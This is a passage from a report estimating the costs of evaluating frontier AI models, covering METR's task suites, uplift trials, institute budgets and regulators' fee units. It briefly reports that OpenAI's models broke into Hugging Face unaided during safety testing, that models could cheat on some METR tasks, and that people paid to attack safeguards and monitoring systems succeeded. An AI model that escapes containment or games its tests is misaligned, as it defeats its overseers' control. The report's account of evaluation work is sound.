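
METR has mostly avoided that expense by estimating human times. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged suite in which only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at 8 hours or more have measured human times. The HCAST contributor explains how weak an estimate can be. Nobody had completed the contributor's task under METR's conditions, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

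In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The estimated speed of AI progress changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An agency that only follows the trend can therefore spend less on timing people, but one that has to decide whether a model has crossed a fixed limit can't.

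### Paying for tasks

METR has also bought tasks from outsiders. In *Bounty*, a 2024 call for tasks, it offered three times the estimated cost of having a person complete the task, plus a bonus for qualities such as relevance to a threat. At $100 an hour and before any bonus, an 8-hour task would earn its author $2,400 and a 40-hour task $12,000. Fifty 40-hour tasks would cost $600,000.

AI models can't yet design evaluations well. When METR asked models to design new ones, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

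### Uplift studies

The largest public experiment on whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

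Hong and colleagues report that participants received hourly pay and a bonus, but don't say how much the trial cost. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average and a four-hour training course, or 152 hours each and about 23,300 hours in all. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would come to about $580,000.

Staff probably cost more. Ten of the paper's twelve authors worked at Active Site, the organization that ran the trial. Ten people working on it for six months at $170,000 a year, the middle of AISI's pay scale, would add $850,000, bringing the total to about $1.4 million before bonuses, laboratory space, equipment and materials. The pay rate, the staff numbers and the six months are all guesses, so the true total could easily be half or double this.

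Even at that price, the trial was too small. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and with so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group, with a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, is

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

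Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require an n of about 250 per group, or 500 people in total. Their pay alone would be about $1.9 million. A cheaper option is to measure partial progress, which provides data from every participant. By that measure, the AI group did somewhat better on all the tasks analyzed, although the evidence was stronger for some tasks than others.

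An agency could not run such a trial for each new model. The trial lasted eight weeks, longer than any period of access listed in the previous section, and the paper appeared six months after it ended. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial. Because participants could switch between three companies' models, the result applies to a generation of AI systems. It therefore makes more sense to include the cost in the agency's fixed budget than to charge it to one model.

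Studies that need only a computer are much cheaper. The table estimates what participants earned, leaving out the staff who ran the studies.

| Study | Participants and time | Hourly pay | Estimated pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology, 2025 | 153 people, 152 hours each | $25 (assumed) | $580,000 |
| Biology on a computer, written tasks | 10 people over two months, assumed 10 to 40 hours a week | $25 (assumed) | $22,000 to $87,000 |
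| METR's first study of software developers, 2025 | 16 people, 246 tasks of about 2 hours | $150 | $74,000 |

The second row covers one part of *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and programming skills did the study's coding tasks.

METR's experience with developers is a reason not to save on participants' pay. For its second study, METR (2026) recruited 57 developers at $50 an hour. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's conclusion that the lower rate affected who took part. A larger problem was that many developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Those who expected the most help from AI were the least likely to join, so the study probably underestimated AI's effect.

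In a newer study design, no one has to work without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes work in which METR assumed an expert rate of $150 an hour. At that rate, eight hours of each participant's time would cost $1,200, and a study with ten people for each of the two models would cost $24,000. This design measures how much more one model helps than another, but it does not measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

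The forum post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* gives a similar estimate. It proposes having engineers use each new model on 50 tasks of about an hour each, which would cost roughly $10,000 per model, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in fields such as cybersecurity. The post suggests that each task might need three engineers, which would triple the cost.

Some human studies may not be worth repeating. Ghanem (2025) said in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI's cyber team had cut back on experiments on fraud and targeted phishing emails because the evidence that AI helps with them was already good enough.

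### Paying people to attack safeguards

An agency can pay by the hour or by results when it hires people to try to defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic paid by results to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter harmful requests and answers. It reported in 2025 that 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. At $100 an hour, the same effort would have cost $300,000. In a week-long public challenge in February 2025, entrants spent an estimated 3,700 hours and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000, or about $15 per hour of everyone's attempts.

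Most entrants in a prize competition are unpaid, but the organizer can't choose who enters or how hard they try, and its staff still have to judge the entries. If nobody wins, the agency can learn little from the prize money about how strong the safeguard is, so it also needs a record of the hours and skill that went into the attempts. An agency that needs a specialist for a particular model will probably have to pay a salary. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems, which would cost about $20,000 at the rate IFP assumes.

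### Unpublished vulnerabilities and secure environments

Security tests can require expensive material. The hardest test is whether a model can exploit a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, because an AI company's customers already defend against published flaws and the model's training data may describe them. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked to build such a test. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

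Twenty flaws would therefore cost $1 million to $2 million, and they could suddenly lose their value if the software's maker found and fixed them. A public agency that kept a flaw secret for testing would also leave everyone who uses the software exposed. One AI company told Canal that its model could search for new flaws itself, which would save the purchase price but make it hard to give two models the same test.

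Testers also need a simulated network for the model to attack, and Ghanem explained why AISI was building its own. Most capture-the-flag tasks use a few small Linux systems that can all reach one another, whereas a company's network has Windows machines, firewalls, monitoring software and many false leads. The lighter software AISI used for simple tasks could not support all of this, so AISI ran its networks as virtual machines on dedicated servers. Ready-made networks existed, but their makers had designed them to train people or test older kinds of AI. Engineers who can build realistic networks are scarce, and most are busy defending real systems.

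Keeping models contained during tests became more urgent in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own during safety testing, according to Axios. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said tighter isolation and monitoring help but do not solve the problem, because it is hard for people to build a secure enclosure for something much smarter than they are.

If four engineers spent six months building one secure environment, their time would cost $340,000 at the middle of AISI's pay scale or $700,000 at IFP's rate. Servers would cost extra. The team size and duration are assumptions. After the environment is built, staff have to keep looking for ways out of it, as AISI did in its two-week search for flaws in its own research platform.

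### How fast tests wear out

A test stops being useful once the best models pass nearly all of it. METR released its enlarged suite in January 2026, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and about twice as many long ones. In its progress report for that winter, METR already described the suite as nearly saturated. On May 8, it added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the tasks take people that long, according to Metavert.

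Near that limit, adding or removing a single task can change the result. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that doing so could have moved the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer.

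Tests can also fail because of leaks and mistakes. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 after finding that models had seen some of its problems in training and that many of the tests it checked rejected correct solutions. As part of its January renewal, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat.

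For a suite like METR's, a simple formula gives the time until the best models reach the longest tasks:

useful life = doubling time × log₂(length of longest tasks / current time horizon)

METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days since 2024. If the longest tasks are eight times as long as the current horizon, the suite lasts for three doublings, or 13 months at the slower rate and just under nine months at the faster one.

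To last two years, the suite would need tasks 48 to 300 times as long as the current horizon. If the horizon is 16 hours, those tasks would take a person between 19 weeks and more than two years of full-time work. Timing people on them would be unreasonably expensive. The formula applies only to tests that measure ability by task length, and a test of safeguards or of biology knowledge could stay useful for a longer or shorter time.

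### Spreading the cost over models

The prices above are enough to sketch a bill for a demanding security suite. The quantities are invented.

| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the tasks | 50 tasks × 40 hours × $100 × 3 | $600,000 |
| Timing people | 50 tasks × 3 attempts × 40 hours × $100 | $600,000 |
| Unpublished flaws | 20 × $75,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Secure environment | 4 engineers × 6 months at $170,000 a year | $340,000 |
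| Total | | $3,040,000 |

How much this adds to the cost of each assessment depends on how many models the agency tests before it has to replace the suite:

suite cost per model = cost of the suite / (models per year × years of use)

Suppose a suite costs $3 million and the agency tests 15 models a year. If the suite lasts two years, it covers 30 models, at $100,000 each. If it lasts nine months, it covers about 11, at roughly $267,000 each. The shorter life raises the yearly cost from $1.5 million to $4 million. The extra $2.5 million would pay for testing about eight more models at the hypothetical agency's marginal cost of $300,000 per model.

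An agency rarely has to replace everything at once. METR kept most of its old tasks in January, and a secure environment can be reused when the tasks that run in it are replaced. If it were enough to replace $1 million of material every nine months, the renewals would cost about $89,000 per model. But the new tasks have to be harder than the old ones, so each renewal is likely to cost more than the last.

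## Institute budgets and contract prices, divided by models tested

The estimates so far add up the costs of each part of an assessment. Another method is to divide an evaluator's whole yearly budget by the number of models it tests. This average includes expenses that are easy to leave out of an itemized estimate, such as management, failed tests and time spent waiting for access. But it also includes the cost of the evaluator's other work, and it depends on what the evaluator counts as testing a model.

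### AISI's average

AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which planned to give it £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), put the total at more than 30 by December 2025.

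Those 25 months give a yearly rate and an average:

30 models × 12 / 25 = 14.4 models a year

£66 million / 14.4 = £4.6 million per model

That is about $6.1 million, or 80 times the $76,000 that the middle staffing case and the illustrative cyber test come to together.

This average is rough, even leaving aside what the money pays for. "More than 30" is a minimum, so the true average is lower. The calculation also applies one year's budget to two years of testing, although the number of tests probably grew. Beaumont writes that AISI tested more systems in 2025 than ever before. If it tested 20 of the 30 models that year, the 2025 average would be £3.3 million.

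AISI's earlier budgets may have been smaller too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports £360 million in government backing but doesn't specify the period. If that sum covers everything from the institute's founding to March 2030, subtracting the £306 million in DSIT's plan leaves £54 million for the period before April 2025. AISI would then have spent about £104 million by the end of 2025, or £3.5 million for each of 30 models.

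### What else AISI's budget pays for

All these averages greatly overstate the cost of a test, because much of AISI's work isn't testing particular models. Of the ten achievements Beaumont lists for 2025, one is testing more models and another is finding flaws in developers' safeguards. The rest include free software for other evaluators, funding for outside researchers, and exercises that prepare government departments for an AI crisis. AISI also published a study with more than 76,000 participants on how AI persuades people.

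AISI reports more than 100 technical staff, as well as people who work on policy, operations and strategy. An employee in the middle of its pay scale costs £128,000 a year, so 100 technical staff would cost £12.8 million, about a fifth of the £66 million. Even if the other staff doubled that cost, more than £40 million would remain for computing, grants, outside contracts and other expenses.

The grants account for only part of the remainder. AISI puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, without saying over how many years. Even if all £15 million came from a single year's budget, excluding it would lower the average per model only from £4.6 million to £3.5 million. The cost of testing each model depends much more on how the institute divides the rest of its money between testing and research. If testing took a quarter of the budget, it would cost £1.15 million per model, and if it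 took a tenth, £460,000.

Some individual tests cost little. The Star reports that AISI's red team, the staff who attack models' safeguards, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. If four people did this work, their time would have cost about £1,500 at the middle of AISI's pay scale. Four is the number of experts the reporter watched attack a different model. The estimate excludes the fixed cost of building the tools the team relies on, such as a custom algorithm that sends a model thousands of automated prompts.

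The count of 30 also mixes full assessments with light ones. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the models as mainly general-purpose language models, with open-source models where relevant. AISI can test an open-source model without the developer's help, but it gets no access before release and no technical discussions with the developer. The depth of testing also varies among closed models. AISI had less time with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but each counts as one model.

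### Later counts and accounts

No good count exists for 2026. DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 repeated "more than 30" (DSIT, 2026). AISI tested at least one more frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February, so including the extra three months, which would raise the average to £5.1 million, would be a mistake. A newer official count may be slow to appear. When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which developers had given AISI early access to their latest models, the minister replied that the government gives no running commentary on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

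The annual report doesn't show how much AISI spent either. Its overview breaks down £15.5 billion of expenditure by budget area, with no separate entry for AISI. The £66 million is therefore a planned figure, and DSIT warned when it published the plan that its figures were a guide and might not match actual spending.

A single study can greatly change the count of models tested. In February 2026, AISI reported on whether language models help with fraud. The study covered 14 models, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). If none of them had been among the first 30, adding them would raise the total to 44 and cut the average cost per model by almost a third. AISI's total spending would be the same, and it would not have tested any of the 14 for cyber or biological risks.

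In October 2026, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), about $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The announcement gave a yearly amount for research on AI and jobs, but did not say what period AISI's money covers. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, repeated the £120 million figure on the day of the Budget, also without a period.

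The yearly budget depends heavily on the period. The table adds the new money to the planned £60 million and shows the average cost per model if AISI kept testing 14.4 models a year. The last column gives the number of models it would have to test to keep that average at £4.6 million.

| Period for the £120 million | Yearly budget | Average at 14.4 models | Models needed to keep the average at £4.6 million |
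|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £180 million | £12.5 million | 39 |
| Three years | £100 million | £6.9 million | 22 |
| Four years | £90 million | £6.3 million | 20 |

AISI may choose to test the same number of models more thoroughly, or spend the money on research and technical standards, which the Treasury also mentions. The average cost per model would then rise sharply even if every existing test became cheaper.

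### CAISI's average

The US center, CAISI, has a much smaller budget. Congress allowed it "up to $10,000,000" for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. This comes from at least $55 million for AI research and measurement at CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). House members cited the same $10 million in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) when asking for more support for NIST.

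IFP estimates that CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, from a $10 million appropriation and a $10 million government technology fund loan that was spread over two years. IFP assumes each employee costs $350,000, so the appropriation alone would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP thinks even a minimal version of the center would need $26 million a year.

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models.

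The yearly rate depends on when the 40 evaluations began. Counting from the joint tests with AISI in late 2024, they span about a year and a half, or about 27 evaluations a year. At that rate, the average cost per evaluation is $375,000 with the $10 million appropriation and about $560,000 with the full $15 million. If the evaluations began earlier, the yearly rate is lower and the average cost is higher.

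CAISI could also count more than one evaluation per model, for example by testing a model for cyber abilities and then for biological risks. With two per model on average, the $15 million budget would come to more than $1.1 million per model. The count of evaluations, too, mixes light and full tests. In the joint test of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI estimated the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, whereas for other models they used more tasks from more areas of security. If each institute adds Kimi K3 to its own total, their combined total will include the same partial test twice.

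The $15 million is too low if NIST's other AI staff do some of the groundwork for CAISI's tests. Dividing the whole $55 million by the 27 evaluations gives about $2 million each, which is certainly too high, because NIST does a lot of AI research unrelated to testing frontier models.

These figures are unlikely to improve soon. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has lost staff, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The same report puts its $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's yearly budget, which matches AISI's planned £60 million, or about $80 million.

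The lack of a cost figure has already affected a funding decision. FedScoop reports that in July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew it because it wasn't possible to know exactly what the center would need. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said she would have supported the amendment.

### METR and Apollo Research

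METR's dated list of results gives a better count than either government institute offers. Between March 6, 2025 and May 8, 2026, METR added time horizons for 20 named models, from DeepSeek-R1 to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and for an unstated number of Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Excluding the Qwen models, that is about 17 models a year.

METR's budget has to be estimated from its staff of about 30 people in mid-2025, who would cost $10.5 million a year at IFP's rate. Dividing this by 17 gives about $610,000 per model. If everyone had earned the highest salary in METR's advertisements, the figure would be about $950,000 per model. Neither figure includes the pay of outside contractors or the tokens that developers give METR.

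As with AISI, much of this money pays for other work. METR's staff also studied software developers, built new tasks and attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems. But METR's time horizon covers a narrower range of risks than AISI's tests. An agency that spent $610,000 per model on METR's approach would learn how long a software task the model can complete, but not whether it helps people make biological weapons.

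The number of results on METR's list can differ from the number of models it has tested. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appears twice because METR measured it again with its enlarged task suite. Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had no time horizons when METR last updated the list, in May. METR publishes a result only when it has an estimate it considers reliable, sometimes long after the work began, so its staff may have spent weeks on a model that is not in the count.

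The list also includes models tested to different depths. METR estimated a time horizon for all of them, but for some, such as GPT-5, it also looked at further risks before release. It tested others to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

METR attributes the gaps in its list to limited capacity. It has about 30 people, many of them busy with research, and could not cover every leading release, even though one test takes only a week or two of calendar time. At that pace, a single team working without pause could in theory test 26 to 52 models a year.

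The available evidence supports only a rough upper limit on Apollo Research's average cost per model. Apollo worked on at least five frontier models between September 2025 and October 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Ten employees at IFP's rate cost $3.5 million a year, so every ten people on Apollo's staff add at most about $700,000 to the average. The assessments varied in depth, and Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6. Excluding that model raises the limit to $875,000 for every ten staff, although Apollo's work on it still cost money.

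### Why the averages differ tenfold

AISI's average of $6.1 million per model tested is ten times METR's, almost entirely because its budget is larger. The two organizations test similar numbers of models, about 14 and 17 a year. AISI has a broader mandate, which includes advising ministers and funding researchers abroad, and it would have those expenses even if it tested no models.

These averages can't be separated into fixed and marginal costs. In the formula B = F + mN, we know each organization's budget B and model count N, but not its fixed cost F or its marginal cost per model m. Comparing AISI with METR doesn't help, because their fixed costs differ. Two years of figures from the same institute could separate the two costs if its fixed cost stayed the same while the number of models changed. DSIT expects AISI's budget to fall from £66 million to £60 million before the new money, but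 without a model count for 2026/27, nobody can tell whether the institute tested fewer models or cut other work.

The averages set an upper limit on the marginal cost. If METR's whole payroll comes to $610,000 per model, the staff time for one more test must cost less than that, as long as the new test resembles the old ones. The middle staffing case of $67,300 and the high case of $418,000 are both below this limit.

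AISI's employees also in effect subsidize its tests by accepting lower pay. Some turned down offers worth millions from AI companies to do what The Star's article calls a "tour of duty". If AISI's 100 technical staff cost as much as METR's best-paid testers, about $543,000 each, its payroll would rise by £28 million a year, almost half of its planned budget. An agency without AISI's reputation or its place near the center of government might have to pay some of that difference.

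### Contract prices

A government can also buy assessments from outside evaluators. Curl's fee system would do this at $200,000 per audit, a third of METR's average cost and about a thirtieth of AISI's. The fee would cover the $76,000 of staff time and computing in the middle case and leave $124,000 toward building tests, management and idle time. An evaluator with METR's average cost would lose about $410,000 on each audit.

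If donors or a government already pay an evaluator's permanent staff, it can accept a contract priced below its average cost, because any fee above the marginal cost leaves it better off. A company without such support has to recover its full average cost from customers in the long run. Two evaluators could therefore quote very different prices for identical work because someone else pays the fixed costs of one of them. If an agency planned to buy all its assessments at the lower price, the evaluator might be unable to expand without more outside funding.

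Prices for parts of an assessment, such as METR's hourly rates for attempting tasks or Anthropic's reward for defeating a safeguard, are easier to interpret because the buyer knows what it gets. But their total again leaves out the cost of the permanent team that chooses the tasks and judges the results.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) suggests a way to build a larger market. AISI would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation body would certify the companies that met them, giving the government a list of possible suppliers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also expect Inspect, AISI's free testing software, to lower costs for new companies if the government keeps supporting it. AISI would then be subsidising the companies, since part of their fixed cost would appear in its budget and raise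 its average cost per model.

Competition could reduce prices, but a buyer would have to specify the depth of testing carefully. A company paid a fixed sum per model has a reason to run fewer attempts and spend less time on elicitation, and if it finds nothing, the buyer can't tell from that result whether the test was thorough.

### Who pays for inference

Evaluators' budgets also understate the resources they use. For example, developers give METR tokens for its tests. The upper estimate for one test is $27,200 at Claude Opus prices, so the tokens for 17 models would be worth at most about $460,000 a year, or 4% of METR's estimated payroll. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, they would be worth about 9% of payroll.

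The gift would be worth far more with longer tasks. At the highest estimate for the suite of week-long tasks, $425,000 per model, inference for 17 models would cost $7.2 million a year, more than two-thirds of METR's payroll. A nonprofit of that size could hardly buy those tokens itself, so developers would have much more influence over which tests it could run.

AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing through the UK's AI Research Resource and supercomputing program. If we assume that those machines last five years and that AISI uses 1% of their capacity, its share is worth £3 million a year, or 5% of its planned budget. AISI can use the machines for research and to test models that anyone can download, but it has to test Claude and GPT models on the developers' servers unless the developers hand over the models.

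Governments have begun to accept such help on a much larger scale. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The credits are for using AI to detect biological threats, not for testing models. They will probably cost the companies less than £200 million to provide, since token prices normally include a profit.

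An agency can keep its accounts comparable by recording free tokens at the price it would otherwise have paid. For METR, this would raise the estimated average per model from $610,000 to at most about $640,000 at Opus prices. The correction is small today, but recording it would let an agency see when it could no longer afford its tests without free tokens.

### Subsidies and independence

The main objection to these subsidies is that a company could punish an evaluator for an unwelcome result by withdrawing its help. It could do this without saying so, by offering less time with the next model, a slower connection or fewer tokens, and the evaluator might soften its reports to avoid this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill.

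An evaluator can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its findings. In September 2026, the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Seventeen days of its planned yearly budget is about £2.8 million, although its staff could work on older models and research in the meantime.

A larger budget would not have solved this problem, because AISI can't buy access to an unreleased model that its developer withholds. Anyone can buy tokens for a released model, and at today's prices an agency could stop relying on free tokens for a modest sum. It would still need a law to end its dependence on developers for early access.

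Evaluators who accept the help can reply that they would see much less without it. The Decoder reports that developers give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. Ordinary customers can't buy either. Free tokens also let nonprofits run tests that only governments and large companies could otherwise afford. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so a developer can't directly pay it more for a favorable report.

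AISI's record partly supports this reply. The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including those of companies that gave it early access. The companies try to fix the problems AISI finds, so they have a reason to keep cooperating. But this evidence is incomplete because AISI keeps much of its research private, and outsiders can't check whether its public reports leave anything out.

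Public funding can also expose an evaluator to outside pressure. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials have been reporting informally to a White House office at its request. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings that would embarrass the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the center more attention and funding. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. That could help the center test OpenAI's models better, but the request shows that a developer can have a say in an evaluator's budget even when taxpayers provide all of it.

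### The averages compared

The table gives the average per model for each evaluator with a usable count of models tested. AISI's figure uses its planned budget for 2025/26, CAISI's uses IFP's estimate of its 2026 funding, and METR's uses the estimated payroll for 30 people.

| Evaluator | Yearly money and count | Average cost | What it includes | What it leaves out | Mixes full and light tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
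| AISI | £66 million, about 14 models | £4.6 million ($6.1 million) per model | Testing, research, grants, free software, policy work | Public supercomputers, developers' free help | Yes |
| CAISI | $15 million, about 27 evaluations | $560,000 per evaluation | Testing, research, standards | Help from the rest of NIST | Yes |
| METR | $10.5 million, about 17 models | $610,000 per model | Testing, research, task building by staff | Free tokens, outside contractors | Yes |

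## Whether one model is a sound unit for a budget

The averages for AISI and METR depend on what each organization counts as one model. Older regulators also had to choose a unit for their work, and three publish enough detail to show what each choice requires.

### Units that other regulators use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies for each application. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*, the fee for fiscal year 2027 is $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data on safety or effectiveness, and half that if it doesn't. A company also pays $416,857 a year for each approved product, up to five per application. A product is one strength of a drug in its final form, such as a 10 mg tablet.

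The application fee is not the cost of one review. When the FDA set the 2026 rates, it explained that by law application fees must bring in 20% of the program's fee revenue and yearly product fees must bring in 80%. Dividing all the fee revenue by the number of full application fees would therefore give five times the fee, or about $23 million. Charging by application works because each application describes a fixed product and the company has already paid for the trials. An AI evaluator has to run most of its tests itself, sometimes on a model that the developer is still changing.

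The US agency that oversees nuclear power bills much of its work by the hour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the rate by dividing the cost of staff and support by the hours that employees spend directly on regulatory work:

$788.9 million / 2.343 million hours = $337 an hour

A full-time employee does about 1,481 hours of direct work a year, excluding leave, training and general administration. Applicants for advanced reactors pay $154 an hour, because Congress excluded support costs from their rate. This reduced rate roughly corresponds to the marginal cost of staff time, while the standard rate roughly corresponds to the average cost.

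Hourly billing works for a task of any size, but the applicant doesn't know the total in advance. The commission has now capped its fees for requests that require a final safety evaluation. Hourly and other service fees bring in $188.2 million a year, compared with $630.6 million from yearly fees, including $5.554 million from each of 95 power reactors. A flat yearly fee suits reactors because they are easy to count and run for decades.

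The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, reports its work in inspections and days. In 2023, it carried out 3,136 field verifications, which took 14,302 days, or about 4.6 days each. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) puts the 2025 count at nearly 3,000. An undated IAEA brochure lists more than 275 inspectors and more than 14,000 days in the field, or only about 51 days per inspector a year.

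The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how staff estimate the time a country would need to obtain weapons material by each possible route, then sort the routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Short routes and those that involve more sensitive material get more frequent and intensive checks, and the IAEA does not assign each site a fixed number of days. Inspectors can cover several routes in one visit, and headquarters staff look for signs of undeclared sites. All this work leads to a judgment about the whole country, so the number of inspections measures the IAEA's activity, not its results. The IAEA reached such judgments for 175 countries in 2024.

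### What counts as one AI model

Developers often sell one model at several levels of reasoning effort. An agency could treat all the levels as one assessment, because they share the same access, tasks and scaffold, and pay extra only for computing and some checking. At GPT-6 Astra's costs on the Artificial Analysis index, adding a low-effort run to a maximum-effort run would raise the computing bill by about 23%. Testing only the highest level is cheaper but can miss the model's best result, as it would have for Claude Fable 5.1.

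Updates are harder to count. AISI suggests retesting a released model after a significant change, such as a new tool, extra training for a particular field, or the ability to take in more text at once. The FDA's fees for medical devices show how an agency could price changes by size. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, lists $636,732 for a full application, $95,510 for a change that gets a 180-day review, and $10,188 for one that needs only 30 days' notice. The smaller fees are 15% and 1.6% of the full one. For the hypothetical agency, which spends $300,000 on each model, the same shares would be $45,000 and $4,800.

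However, a device maker can usually say which part it has changed, whereas a developer that trains a model a little more may not know which abilities have improved, so the agency would have to test the update to find out whether it was minor. If that screening cost $50,000, the figure assumed earlier, it would already exceed either of the smaller shares.

Counting each update as a separate version also changes the average cost. Suppose every model gets two updates a year and testing each update costs $45,000. The hypothetical agency then spends $390,000 per model, and the $6 million left after its fixed cost covers 15 models and their 30 updates. With the fixed cost included, the agency could report an average of $1.3 million for each of 15 models or $444,000 for each of 45 versions.

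Sometimes the model stays the same and the software around it, called a scaffold, improves. AISI lists new agent frameworks and newly discovered ways around safeguards as reasons to test again. The agency would then have more work even though the number of models had not risen. A change of scaffold can affect results a lot, as METR found when it tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with two scaffolds. A better scaffold could also affect every model still in use. Repeating the illustrative cyber test on ten models would cost $86,500 in computing, so the agency should probably start with the strongest model and test the others only if that model's results improve a lot. Each rerun would count as a partial assessment.

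If a developer uses a model only inside the company, there is no release date to prompt a test, and training can produce many saved versions. AISI suggests testing when a model passes the previous best during training. The agency would then do one assessment for each major advance, however many versions the developer saves, but it would depend on the developer to report the advance. The risk also depends on what the company lets the model do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* looked at the use of AI agents inside four companies, so it is closer to an inspection of the companies than a test of one model.

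Anyone can download and alter an open-weight model, so there could be more versions than any agency could test. An agency could instead do one deeper assessment in which its own staff try to alter the model. AISI already trains models further on particular tasks, and tries to break their safeguards, to find out what they can do. The agency could then report how much time, money and skill someone would need to make the model dangerous, much as the IAEA estimates how long a country would take to obtain weapons material. This would count as one assessment at a higher price. The estimate would go out of date as training methods improved, so the agency would still need to screen the most widely used altered versions.

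### The case for counting models

Outsiders can easily check a count of models. Anyone can work out METR's yearly rate from its dated list of results, but no evaluator publishes a similar record of staff time. Developers also decide whether to release a particular model, so a result for that model can arrive while someone can still act on it. If two agencies test the same model, they can compare their findings and costs.

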